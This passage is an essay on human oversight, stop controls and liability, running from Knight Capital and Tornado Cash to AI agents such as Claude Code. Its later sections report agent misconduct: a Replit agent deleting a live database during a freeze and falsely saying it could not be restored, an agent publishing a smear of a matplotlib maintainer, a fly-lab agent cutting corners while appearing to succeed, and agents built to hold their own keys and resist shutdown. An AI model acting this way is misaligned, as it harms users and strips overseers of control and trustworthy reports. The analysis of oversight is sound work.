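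A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might also have rewarded token review. It was meant to help people sue over harm from AI, but Laux reports that the draft apparently didn't apply where a human overseer came between the AI's output and the damage. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, which leaves a gap because the product liability directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination. Someone wrongly denied a loan because of a credit score would have to rely on other laws.

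California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, is narrower. If a plaintiff alleges that an AI caused harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used it can't argue that the AI acted autonomously. The defendant can still dispute what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable, or point to another person's fault. So a company can no longer blame the AI, but it can still blame the clerk for not noticing the error, whereas the EU directive makes blaming the clerk less useful too. Both laws are too new for anyone to know how much more careful they will make companies.

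### Whether more human involvement blurs responsibility

Chiodo and colleagues think the law should distinguish between kinds of human involvement, and they do so using a model from computer science called an oracle machine. This is a program that can pause to query an outside source, the oracle, for answers it can't compute itself. Here the oracle is a person. They call a question a "real query" if different answers leave different sets of results open to the program, not counting the person's power to stop it.

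| Type | Real queries | Example: a route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | It offers one route, which the driver accepts or ignores |
| Endpoint action | One, whose answer is the final result | It offers a fast, an economical and a reliable route, and the driver picks one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, perhaps with no fixed limit | The driver wants to visit a sibling; it asks when, who is coming and what they need to bring, and may end up suggesting the train |

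Let *x* be the input, *m* the program and *h* the person's response. Under trivial monitoring, the result is *m(x)* or nothing. With an endpoint action, the result is *h(m(x))*, because the person's choice completes the calculation. In an involved interaction, the program sends the person a question based on *x*, uses *x* and the answer to form the next question, and repeats this until it has a result.

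The SCHUFA case shows why the type can be hard to identify. The bank seemed to perform an endpoint action, since it received a score and then decided. But if it simply lends to everyone above a cut-off, *h* is a fixed rule that a computer could apply, and the person contributes nothing. Chiodo and colleagues would prefer an involved interaction, in which the software might prompt the lender to say whether an applicant's postcode is relevant. They argue that this would make oversight more meaningful and the result easier to explain, because each prompt shows something about what the program is doing.

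They also claim that it unavoidably makes legal responsibility harder to assign, even though it makes the system easier to explain. Each answer changes the later questions, and each question influences how the person thinks, so after a long exchange it may be impossible to tell which step caused a bad result. A single approval at the end makes the person's contribution obvious but leaves the rest of the process hidden.

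This argument has some merit. If a loan officer answers 15 questions and the bank wrongly refuses the loan, she may not know which answer was decisive. But the mathematics doesn't prove a general trade-off between explainability and responsibility. It defines the types by their real queries and includes no measure of either. According to the paper, 20 yes-or-no questions, fixed in advance, are also essentially equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) options. The questions would leave a far more readable record than the list, but the person would have the same influence on the result, so in this case at least, the better explanation doesn't reduce responsibility.

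The paper's own cases also cast doubt on the idea that simple arrangements make responsibility clear. It classes the fire alarm at Notre-Dame cathedral as an endpoint action. In April 2019 the system sent a message saying "fire" without giving the exact place. The employee on duty, who was on his third day and working alone, had to send a guard to check, and the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee rang his manager, who didn't answer at first. Nobody called the fire brigade for more than 30 minutes. The single human decision makes the employee an easy scapegoat, but it doesn't settle who was responsible. The paper attributes the delay to the vague message, the lack of training and support, and the French practice of not connecting alarms directly to the fire brigade.

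A long exchange needn't leave responsibility unclear either. If the bank keeps a log and a copy of the software, engineers can often rerun the case with one answer changed and see whether the result changes. This test is imperfect because the officer might have answered the later questions differently, but it provides much more evidence than a single click. A full record also helps with accountability in the wider sense, because the company can explain what it did even when nobody can prove which step caused the harm.

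The claim is strongest where a claimant must prove causation before a court can make anyone pay, and legislators and judges can relax that requirement. Chiodo and colleagues point to British workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could show whose fibres were responsible, so the courts held employers liable for increasing the risk, sometimes in proportion to how long each had exposed the worker. Parliament then let victims claim the whole sum from one employer, which could recover the other employers' shares from them. A court could treat the developer and deployer of an AI system in the same way, without first working out which of the loan officer's 15 answers caused the harm.

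## Financial software with and without a stop control

Courts can spend years deciding who caused a loss, as they did with asbestos. American stock market rules avoid some of that work by making brokers responsible in advance for every order sent under their identifiers, whoever wrote the software. Brokers must also have working controls to block bad orders. Knight Capital, a broker whose controls were inadequate, lost more than $460 million through a software error in August 2012. The developers of Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from, went further in 2020 and deliberately gave up their power to change or stop its core.

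### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. One of its systems, an order router, carried out customers' orders by sending smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, describes what went wrong with the router.

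The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was designed to stop when a running count of the shares traded showed that an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router without testing whether Power Peg still stopped when it should. It didn't, but the fault did no harm for seven years because nobody was using the function.

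In the summer of 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and on that server the setting still started Power Peg. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

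In roughly the hour and a half before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the faulty function, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and its staff generally didn't read them, so the warning had no effect.

When trading began at 9:30, Power Peg started sending out orders and kept sending them after the customers' orders had been filled. From 212 customer orders, it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

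As the market opened, senior staff at Knight noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. The monitoring screen gave no alarm, didn't display the limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

Presumably somebody could have disconnected the router, but Knight had no procedure for halting it and no guidance on when to do so. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made those servers start Power Peg too.

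Knight's stop control was therefore nominal, though for a different reason from a bored safety driver's. Knight's staff had 45 minutes, long enough to act, and switching off a router is much easier than stabilising an aircraft. If Knight had told them to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards, they might have stopped the router within five minutes. That would have limited the loss to about $50 million, assuming losses built up evenly. An automatic cut-off, which Bainbridge advised for failures that unfold within seconds, would have been better still. Knight already had one for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

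### The market access rule

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident less than two years earlier. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) explains that brokers were already legally responsible for all trading under their identifiers. Some still let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to an exchange with no checks, which was called "naked" access. These brokers might not know what trades their customers were making or have any way to stop them. They had accountability without control, one of the mismatches Grote and colleagues describe, and accepted it because their customers wanted speed.

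In an SEC example, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, left the responsibility with brokers and required them to have the means to meet it. Before an order reaches the market, a broker's controls must reject it if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price, size or repetition looks wrong. The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't loosen them to trade faster. A broker may hand certain regulatory checks to another registered broker that knows the end customer better, but it stays responsible overall. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

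Nobody has to approve each order. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) allows manual checks on a trade that a floor broker takes by telephone and writes on paper, but requires automatic checks once any electronic system is involved. People choose the limits when they have time to think, much as Santoro wants commanders to do with weapons, and software applies them faster than any trader could. The broker can still adjust the limits during the day. Some small firms objected that the fraction of a second added by the checks would ruin their trading strategies. The SEC replied that the danger to everyone else in the market justified the delay.

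The rule had applied to Knight since July 2011, with some requirements deferred until that November. Knight had reviewed its controls and decided that they complied, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

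The chief executive's certificate had little value either. Because of a drafting mistake, the one he signed in March 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule. He didn't notice and believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had given him statements with a similar mistake. The SEC found the certificate defective because of its wording, but a correctly worded one would also have been wrong about the router. An executive who signs whatever his staff give him is in much the same position as the office manager with her expense claims, except that he can order a proper check.

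In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls. Its trading loss was about 38 times the penalty.

Few companies could have had more reason to be careful than Knight, which ran the router, was legally responsible for the orders, and paid for the mistake with its own money. It still didn't have a second person check the installation. This counts against the claim that developers and deployers will take enough care once the blame falls on them, at least when they haven't thought of the danger. Other brokers may have been more careful, and accidents that the rule prevented wouldn't have made the news. But the naked-access brokers had also been liable for their customers' orders, and the SEC seems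 right to have required brake-like controls instead of relying on liability alone.

In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, and some other investors also lost out by getting worse prices as a result. A firm that counted only its own losses would have undervalued a stop control.

### How Tornado Cash's developers gave up control

Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Anyone can see the payments on it, though the ledger shows account addresses instead of names. Anyone who learns which address is yours can look up everything you have done with it.

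A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs automatically when a user sends it a transaction. It need not be a legal contract. Some smart contracts have an administrator key, a secret code that lets its holder change, pause or replace the program. *Van Loon v. TREA* (Willett, 2024), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, calls a smart contract mutable if somebody can change it and immutable if nobody can. The developers can make a mutable contract immutable, but they cannot reverse that change.

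The main Tornado Cash contracts are pools that mix people's money. Suppose Anna deposits 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, in a pool where many others have deposited the same amount. She receives a password and later uses it to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. An observer can see her deposit and all the withdrawals, but can't easily tell which withdrawal was hers. If Anna were the only user, the withdrawal would clearly be hers, so the pools need many users.

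Roman Storm, Roman Semenov, Alexey Pertsev and others launched Tornado Cash in 2019. At first they kept the power to update the pools, but in 2020 they announced a "trusted setup ceremony" to give it up. More than 1,100 people took part, and at least 20 contracts became permanently unchangeable. Since then nobody has been able to alter the pools, remove them or stop anyone from using them.

Tornado Cash's developers removed human control over the pools but not over several services around them, including some that made money. They later created a token, TORN, whose holders can vote on optional features. The register of "relayers" can also be changed. Relayers pay users' transaction fees in return for a cut of the withdrawal, so that users don't reveal themselves by paying. Some of the relayers' fees go to people who have locked up their TORN.

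### Sanctions on software that nobody owns

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, blacklisted Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to deal with it. The Lazarus Group, hackers linked to North Korea, had used Tornado Cash to launder stolen cryptocurrency. The court put the group's thefts at just under $1 billion and noted that North Korea spends laundered money on weapons.

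Six users sued, none of whom had been accused of money laundering. One had used Tornado Cash to donate money to Ukraine without Russian hackers tracing the donation to him. Another started using it after learning that someone had linked his cryptocurrency to his physical address.

Their appeal depended on the meaning of "property" in a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that the unchangeable pools were not property because nobody can own them. The court reasoned that an owner must have at least some control over a thing and be able to exclude others from it, and that nobody can control the pools or stop others from using them.

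OFAC's definition of property includes contracts and services, but the appeal judges thought the pools were neither. A contract needs at least two parties, and there was nobody on the other side. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. The appeal judges answered that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. They also considered the pools a tool for providing a service rather than a service.

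The pools therefore fell outside the sanctions law because the developers had given up control of them. The judges suggested that a mixer somebody still controlled could involve a contract with its users, and that its operator could at least disconnect it if the government imposed sanctions. They recognised the "real-world downsides" of leaving uncontrollable technology outside OFAC's reach, but said that only Congress could change the law.

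They also observed that the pools kept running despite the sanctions, so the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. The sanctions probably had more effect than this suggests, because law-abiding Americans had good reason to stay away, and a pool with fewer honest users hides the remaining users less well. The government couldn't switch the pools off, and sanctions were a crude substitute because they hurt innocent users in order to inconvenience guilty ones.

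Treasury chose not to appeal and lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) notes that Treasury presented this decision as discretionary, given the "novel legal and policy issues" in the case. OFAC (2025) kept its separate sanctions on Semenov, who, unlike the pools, is a person and can own property.

### The prosecution of Roman Storm

The pools were out of the government's reach, but it could still prosecute the people who built them. Federal prosecutors in New York had charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues (2025), in *A Whirlwind of Change*, point out that neither the Fifth Circuit's ruling nor the end of the sanctions directly affected these charges. Whether software can be property is a separate question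 from whether a person joined a criminal conspiracy.

Control was still central to Storm's defence. His lawyers argued that he couldn't have stopped criminals from using pools he had no power to change. Prosecutors focused on what the developers still ran, such as the website most people used to reach the pools, and on the money the developers made from the business.

In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted Storm of conspiracy to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury couldn't agree on the more serious money laundering and sanctions charges, so prosecutors could try him again on both. The following month he asked the judge to overturn the conviction. A Dutch court had convicted Pertsev of money laundering in 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed.

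Someone who favours removing overrides could cite these convictions as support, since the developers gave up control and were still held responsible. In one respect they were easier to blame than Cruise's or Boeing's managers, because a few named people had built the system. But giving up the key also gave Storm his best argument. The jury's split suggests the argument may have had some effect, though jurors don't give reasons. Storm's conviction also rests largely on the parts of the business that people continued to run. If the developers had published the pools anonymously and had no website, fees or token, prosecutors would have had a much weaker case.

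Even convicting Storm on every charge wouldn't have stopped the pools, because he has no way to switch them off. A broker, by contrast, can disconnect a faulty router and will do so if a court orders it. Punishing Storm may discourage other developers from building mixers, or it may encourage them to stay anonymous.

### Whether unchangeable code is safer

Making code unchangeable can protect users, which is a better reason to do it than avoiding the police. Whoever holds an administrator key can often take the users' money, and so can anyone who steals the key. A criminal could threaten the holder, and a government could order the holder to freeze a dissident's savings. If no key exists, none of this can happen. Users can inspect the published code and don't have to trust the developers to be honest or to resist pressure.

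In May 2023, an attacker got Tornado Cash's token holders to approve a proposal containing hidden code, then used the code to gain enough votes to control the parts of the project that could be changed. The attacker took tokens from the voting contract but couldn't take the deposits in the pools. If token holders had been able to change the pools, the attacker might have emptied them.

But no one can repair unchangeable code either. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed shared code that hundreds of wallets from the company Parity depended on. The owners couldn't connect their wallets to a replacement, and more than 500,000 ether, then worth about $150 million, has been stuck ever since. Nobody had stolen the money and everyone agreed who owned it, but no one had the authority to return it. Inspecting published code only helps if somebody spots the fault before it does harm, and faults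 can go unnoticed for years, as Knight's Power Peg did. The same problem would arise with any program that had sole control of its own money, including an AI agent that held its own keys.

A developer can limit both who can use an override key and what it can do. The key could require several people in different countries to act together, which makes it harder to steal. It could also allow them only to stop new deposits, while everyone already in the pool remained free to withdraw. A thief who stole that key could block deposits but couldn't use it to take users' money. If somebody discovered a serious bug, the key holders could keep new money out while people moved their existing deposits elsewhere. For most financial software, this limited stop control seems clearly better than none.

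The choice was harder for Tornado Cash because its users wanted protection from, among other things, the government's power to close the pools. The man donating to Ukraine feared Russian hackers, not the Treasury, but a key that let officials block the Lazarus Group would also have let them block him. A limited key protects against theft and helps with bugs, but it doesn't protect against a government that can order the key's holders to use it. People who think governments should sometimes have that power will see this as an advantage, while those who disagree will need to explain what should happen when someone uses the pool to launder money for a weapons programme.

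## AI agents, from approval prompts to agents no one can stop

Nobody can stop the Tornado Cash pools, but they only follow their published code, whereas an AI agent works out its own steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, using outside services or messaging other agents. If a shopkeeper asks an agent to make her website load faster, it might read the site's files, decide which part is slow, rewrite it, test the change, and clear out a database table that seems unused. Her request didn't mention the database, because she had no reason to expect the agent to touch it, so she didn't tell the agent to leave it alone.

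### Five ways to control an agent

| Design | Who can correct the agent | When |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every step | The user | Before each action |
| Approval for risky steps only | A rule or automatic check, and the user when it refers something to her | Before the actions it treats as risky |
| Sandbox | The user, by inspecting the work or discarding it | Before anything leaves the sandbox |
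| Free running with a pause button | Whoever is watching | After the agent has started to act |
| No stop control | Nobody who set it up, though perhaps a company whose machines or services it uses | When that company notices and cuts it off |

Under step approval, the shopkeeper would see the command that clears the table and could refuse it if she understood it. With approval for risky steps only, the agent could edit files freely but would need her approval before deleting anything. If it ran freely, she would have to press pause before the deletion finished, and that may take less than a second.

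A sandbox is an isolated area of a computer. The agent would work there on a copy of the website, and she could delete it if she disliked the result. This limits the damage without requiring anyone's constant attention, but it is awkward to use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each new ability needs configuring and that network access breaks the isolation.

All five designs concern what someone can do during a single task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this real-time oversight and distinguishes it from systemic oversight, in which developers look for patterns across many tasks and redesign or retrain the system. It adds a compliance layer, in which someone enforces regulations and contracts. A developer who studies a hundred accidental deletions can't restore the shopkeeper's table, but can make the next deletion less likely.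 An agent can therefore have weak real-time oversight while its developer corrects it effectively over time.

### What people catch when they approve every step

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asked users to approve each action by default. They approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably harmless, so that figure doesn't prove that users weren't reading them.

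To test whether people catch dangerous commands when asked to approve them, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, each tester received a request to approve a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automatic check, in which another AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

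The automatic check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding human approval to the automatic check would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped by about half a percentage point.

The testers weren't working on their own code, and approving the command did no harm. A programmer whose customers' records were at stake might read more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, since business customers who use the automatic check complete about 25% more code changes. But its data from real use also favor the automatic check. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different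 kinds of work.

Many users had already weakened step approval. By June 2026, nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from a command line had created standing permissions, many broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Without an automatic check, these people would often have had no check.

The automatic check lets the agent read files and edit the project it is working on, because the user can reverse those edits. It reviews most other actions before they happen. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to go back to the user.

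In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This is close to what advocates of removal recommend. It looks justified, because people performed the old check badly and the new one works better. Users can still interrupt the agent or go back to approving each step.

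It is less clear that responsibility moved to Anthropic along with the work. The company warns that the check doesn't eliminate risk and advises users to review important changes to live systems themselves. If the check allowed a command that wiped a customer's records, Anthropic could point to that advice. But because the customer would no longer have clicked "approve", Anthropic would have to explain why its own software had let the command through.

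### Why fewer approvals can mean more intervention

Anthropic's February study found that experienced users approve fewer actions but interrupt more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. People with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

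Part of this is a change in how people supervise the agent. Someone who approves each action rarely needs to interrupt, because the agent already stops for her approval. Once she lets it run, she has to interrupt it to change anything.

Attention probably matters too. Suppose a programmer can give an agent ten minutes of careful thought in an afternoon. If it sends her 200 prompts, she has three seconds for each, enough to read a command but rarely enough to work out what it will do. If she instead spends five minutes on the agent's plan and five on the half-finished result, she may notice that the agent is solving the wrong problem, which she couldn't have seen from any single command. Claude Code's users seem to examine plans more critically, since they reject 39% of plans and only 3% of individual permission requests.

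People also intervene for reasons other than safety. The most common reason for interrupting was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People may reject a plan because they prefer a different design. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more help. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

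Interrupting also works only for mistakes that take a while to unfold. A user can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, but she probably can't stop one that deletes a database with a single command. This is a reason to keep step approval for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. At that rate, a user whose agent took 200 actions would get one or two requests and could read them properly. Irreversible actions are hard to identify, though, because the same command may be harmless on a test system and disastrous on a live one.

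Anthropic concludes that lawmakers should ask whether people can monitor an agent and step in, rather than require them to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents, so this conclusion serves its interests, but the company's experiment with the planted commands supports the conclusion.

### How agents can wear down their overseers

Someone who monitors an agent instead of approving its steps still has to recognise when it goes wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that using agents gradually erodes this ability.

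Agents produce more plans, messages and code than their users can read, and ask for approval so often that people become inattentive. Bainbridge's point about fading skills also applies, and beginners may never learn the work. Users come to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code that passes its tests is correct.

Mitchell and colleagues add a danger specific to AI, that poor oversight could make later agents harder to oversee. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of their work. A tired user tends to approve whatever reads smoothly. If developers treat that approval as evidence of success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which give later users even less reason to look closely.

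In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, which supports the claim about fatigue. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. It comes largely from other kinds of automation, users' own reports and early research on brain activity in people who write essays with AI. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility and don't measure it. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users is also slight evidence against their argument, though someone could interrupt an agent more often while getting worse at writing code without one.

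Mitchell and colleagues want to repair human oversight rather than remove it. Developers could group related actions into one review or hold only consequential steps for approval. Employers could rotate overseers, give them regular practice without AI, and avoid assigning the job to anyone who benefits from quick approval. Like the EDPS, Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors and having overseers record their own view first. Rotation still works when an overseer is too tired to notice her own lapses.

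But users may dislike a system that makes them think harder, and a company that markets its agents as fast has little reason to slow them down. Recording how long each person spends on a review is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. They disagree with people who expect better explanations or better-behaved models to solve the problem instead. They argue that tired people don't read explanations closely, and that models trained on users' preferences may learn to give answers that are pleasant rather than easy to check.

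### Checking agents in a fruit fly laboratory

Passi and Singh observed a laboratory whose experts wanted to find mistakes but still found agents hard to check. The scientists gave agents ordinary research tasks, then examined the results and the records of how the agents had worked. In one task, an agent had to measure how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed, then average those figures across the group. Its answer fell within the expected range, so at first the agent appeared to have succeeded.

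When the scientists examined the agent's steps, they found that it had measured one fly and used it to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to average speed. A pause button wouldn't have helped, because nothing looked wrong while the agent was running, and anyone asked to approve the final figure would probably have done so. The scientists caught the error because they had time to investigate and knew how the calculation should have been done.

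Few users would make that effort every time. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find which two American presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper.

Ryo, the lead researcher on the fly project, found a quicker check for another task, in which agents had to identify when a walking fly's leg was on the ground. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted both and looked for lines that rose and fell in opposite directions. The plot showed him at a glance whether the agent was analysing the right thing, but a small error might not show up. One programming language the laboratory used counts from zero and another from one, so an agent moving data between them could shift every label by one video frame without visibly changing the plot.

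The laboratory also debated how much to tell agents in advance. In one small experiment, detailed instructions produced slightly better results than brief ones but cost more to run. And a scientist who has to spell out every step loses much of the benefit of using an agent, and may end up testing her own instructions instead of the agent's ability.

Passi and Singh recommend that developers let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also want organisations that use agents to decide, before anything goes wrong, who can halt an agent or take away its passwords, and to arrange access to the supplier's records. These measures would make a nominal override more like the one in the laboratory, where people can reject a bad result because they have the time and evidence to recognise it.

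### The deleted Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent made by Replit. He was "vibe coding", describing what he wanted in ordinary language and letting the AI write the program. During a freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing, it deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. SaaStr reports that the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters against making changes.

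Lemkin had the authority to order a freeze and did so clearly, but nothing in Replit's system enforced it, so the freeze was what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. He also didn't know that the test version of his app shared a database with the live one. A professional programmer might have asked about this, but vibe coding appeals to people who aren't programmers.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, according to Fortune (2025). This was false. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, described a way to return a project and its database to an earlier state, but the agent had no access to it. Lemkin recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up, and the false answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion.

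The agent also produced an apology, calling the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part". The apology provides no accountability, since an agent can't pay damages or lose its job. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, took responsibility. He called the deletion unacceptable, said it should never have been possible, and announced changes within days. Replit was to compensate Lemkin, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. California's AB 316 now bars developers from blaming an AI's autonomy in court, but it was not yet in force when Masad took responsibility.

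Replit's most important repair was to connect the agent's sessions to a development database separate from the live one, so the agent's changes don't directly affect live data. This is better than asking users to approve more commands, because it works even when nobody is paying attention. Replit also made it easier to restore earlier versions and worked on a mode in which users could discuss plans without the agent changing anything. SaaStr still complained that users couldn't enforce a true freeze.

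Replit still drew blame even though Lemkin remained in charge. He had a large audience, knew which company had made the agent, and published what happened as he went along. A less prominent customer might have had more trouble getting the chief executive's attention.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the code, which Willison (2026) describes as clearly AI-generated. The agent behind the account, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh, who had no company to complain to.

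According to 404 Media, the post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and claimed he had rejected the code because he had decided AI agents weren't welcome. The agent had searched his past work for evidence of hypocrisy. It ran on OpenClaw, which the law firm Baker Botts describes as software that lets a language model run persistently with deep access to a computer. Nobody knew who had set the agent up, and The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that it was still active and no one had claimed responsibility.

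The operator later came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's account of the case on The Shamblog, quotes a statement in which the operator described the agent as a social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually sent a reply such as "you respond, dont ask me". After people objected to the post, the operator told the agent only to act more professionally and left it running for six more days.

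The operator therefore had a real override and plenty of time to use it. A short message might have changed what the agent did, and the operator could have shut it down. But Sterz and colleagues say an overseer must also want to reduce the risk, and this one seems to have been more interested in watching what happened. Anonymity made it easier to just watch. In Grote and colleagues' terms, the operator had control without accountability, and so had little reason to use it.

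Shambaugh couldn't verify the operator's explanation. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human had only pretended to be an AI. One piece of evidence for the agent's independence was that its code, attack and later apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity. Even a true explanation would not have made the operator accountable, because nobody could question an unnamed person further or impose consequences.

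The model companies couldn't easily have stepped in either, because the operator switched between models from several providers and no single provider could see everything the agent was doing. On his blog, The Shamblog, Shambaugh has called for rules that would identify AI agents, make them traceable to an owner and hold their operators liable. He points out that safeguards at the large AI companies don't cover openly available models that people run on their own computers.

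The harm was also harder to undo than Replit's deletion. The agent published an apology but left the attack online, and deleting the post wouldn't have reached everyone who had already read it. The news site Ars Technica then had to withdraw an article about the case because it contained quotations an AI had invented. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub, which hosted the code, to keep the agent's account as a public record. The account has since become inactive.

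### Agents that hold their own keys

MJ Rathbun's operator could have ended the experiment at any time. A team from Teleport and the AI company Nous Research wanted to give up most of that power over its own agent and prove that it had done so. Several social media accounts were supposedly run by AI, but the people who had set them up knew the passwords and could have written the posts themselves. The team's agent, TEE_HEE, started on 29 October 2024, according to Phala, whose software it used.

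The agent ran inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer's hardware that even the machine's owner can't inspect or alter. According to Nous Research, the team gave the program the passwords to an email account and an account on the social network X. From inside the sealed hardware, the program replaced both passwords with new ones that no person had seen, removed linked phone numbers and apps, and logged everyone else out. It then created a secret key to an Ethereum address so that it could hold money. The hardware issued a signed certificate that outsiders could compare with the published code. After that, the agent posted every 30 minutes, and its makers could neither write its posts nor delete them.

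The team promised that this would be temporary. Seven days after launch, the program would reveal the account's credentials to an administrator, who could take the account back or pass it to another AI. The team could "pull the power plug" at any time on the only machine that ran the agent, but for that first week they couldn't correct a bad post and let the agent continue. Other companies also had some power over the agent. X could presumably have suspended the account, and the agent depended on an outside service, OpenRouter, to run its language model.

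Shutting the agent down might not have fixed everything. Nous Research says the Ethereum key never left the sealed hardware, so any money the agent held could have been stuck, as it was for Parity's customers. Phala's timeline also says that an outsider created a cryptocurrency token in the agent's name 34 minutes after the makers announced the experiment. The makers could no longer post from the agent's account, so they couldn't use it to warn its followers.

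Some companies want agents to have much more independence. Ritual lists "immortality" and "emancipation" among its goals, and doesn't consider a system an agent until it can keep its own keys, computing power and money. An agent that paid for computers in several countries couldn't be shut down from any one place. Like an unchangeable smart contract, it could keep running after its makers wanted it to stop, but it would also keep choosing new things to do.

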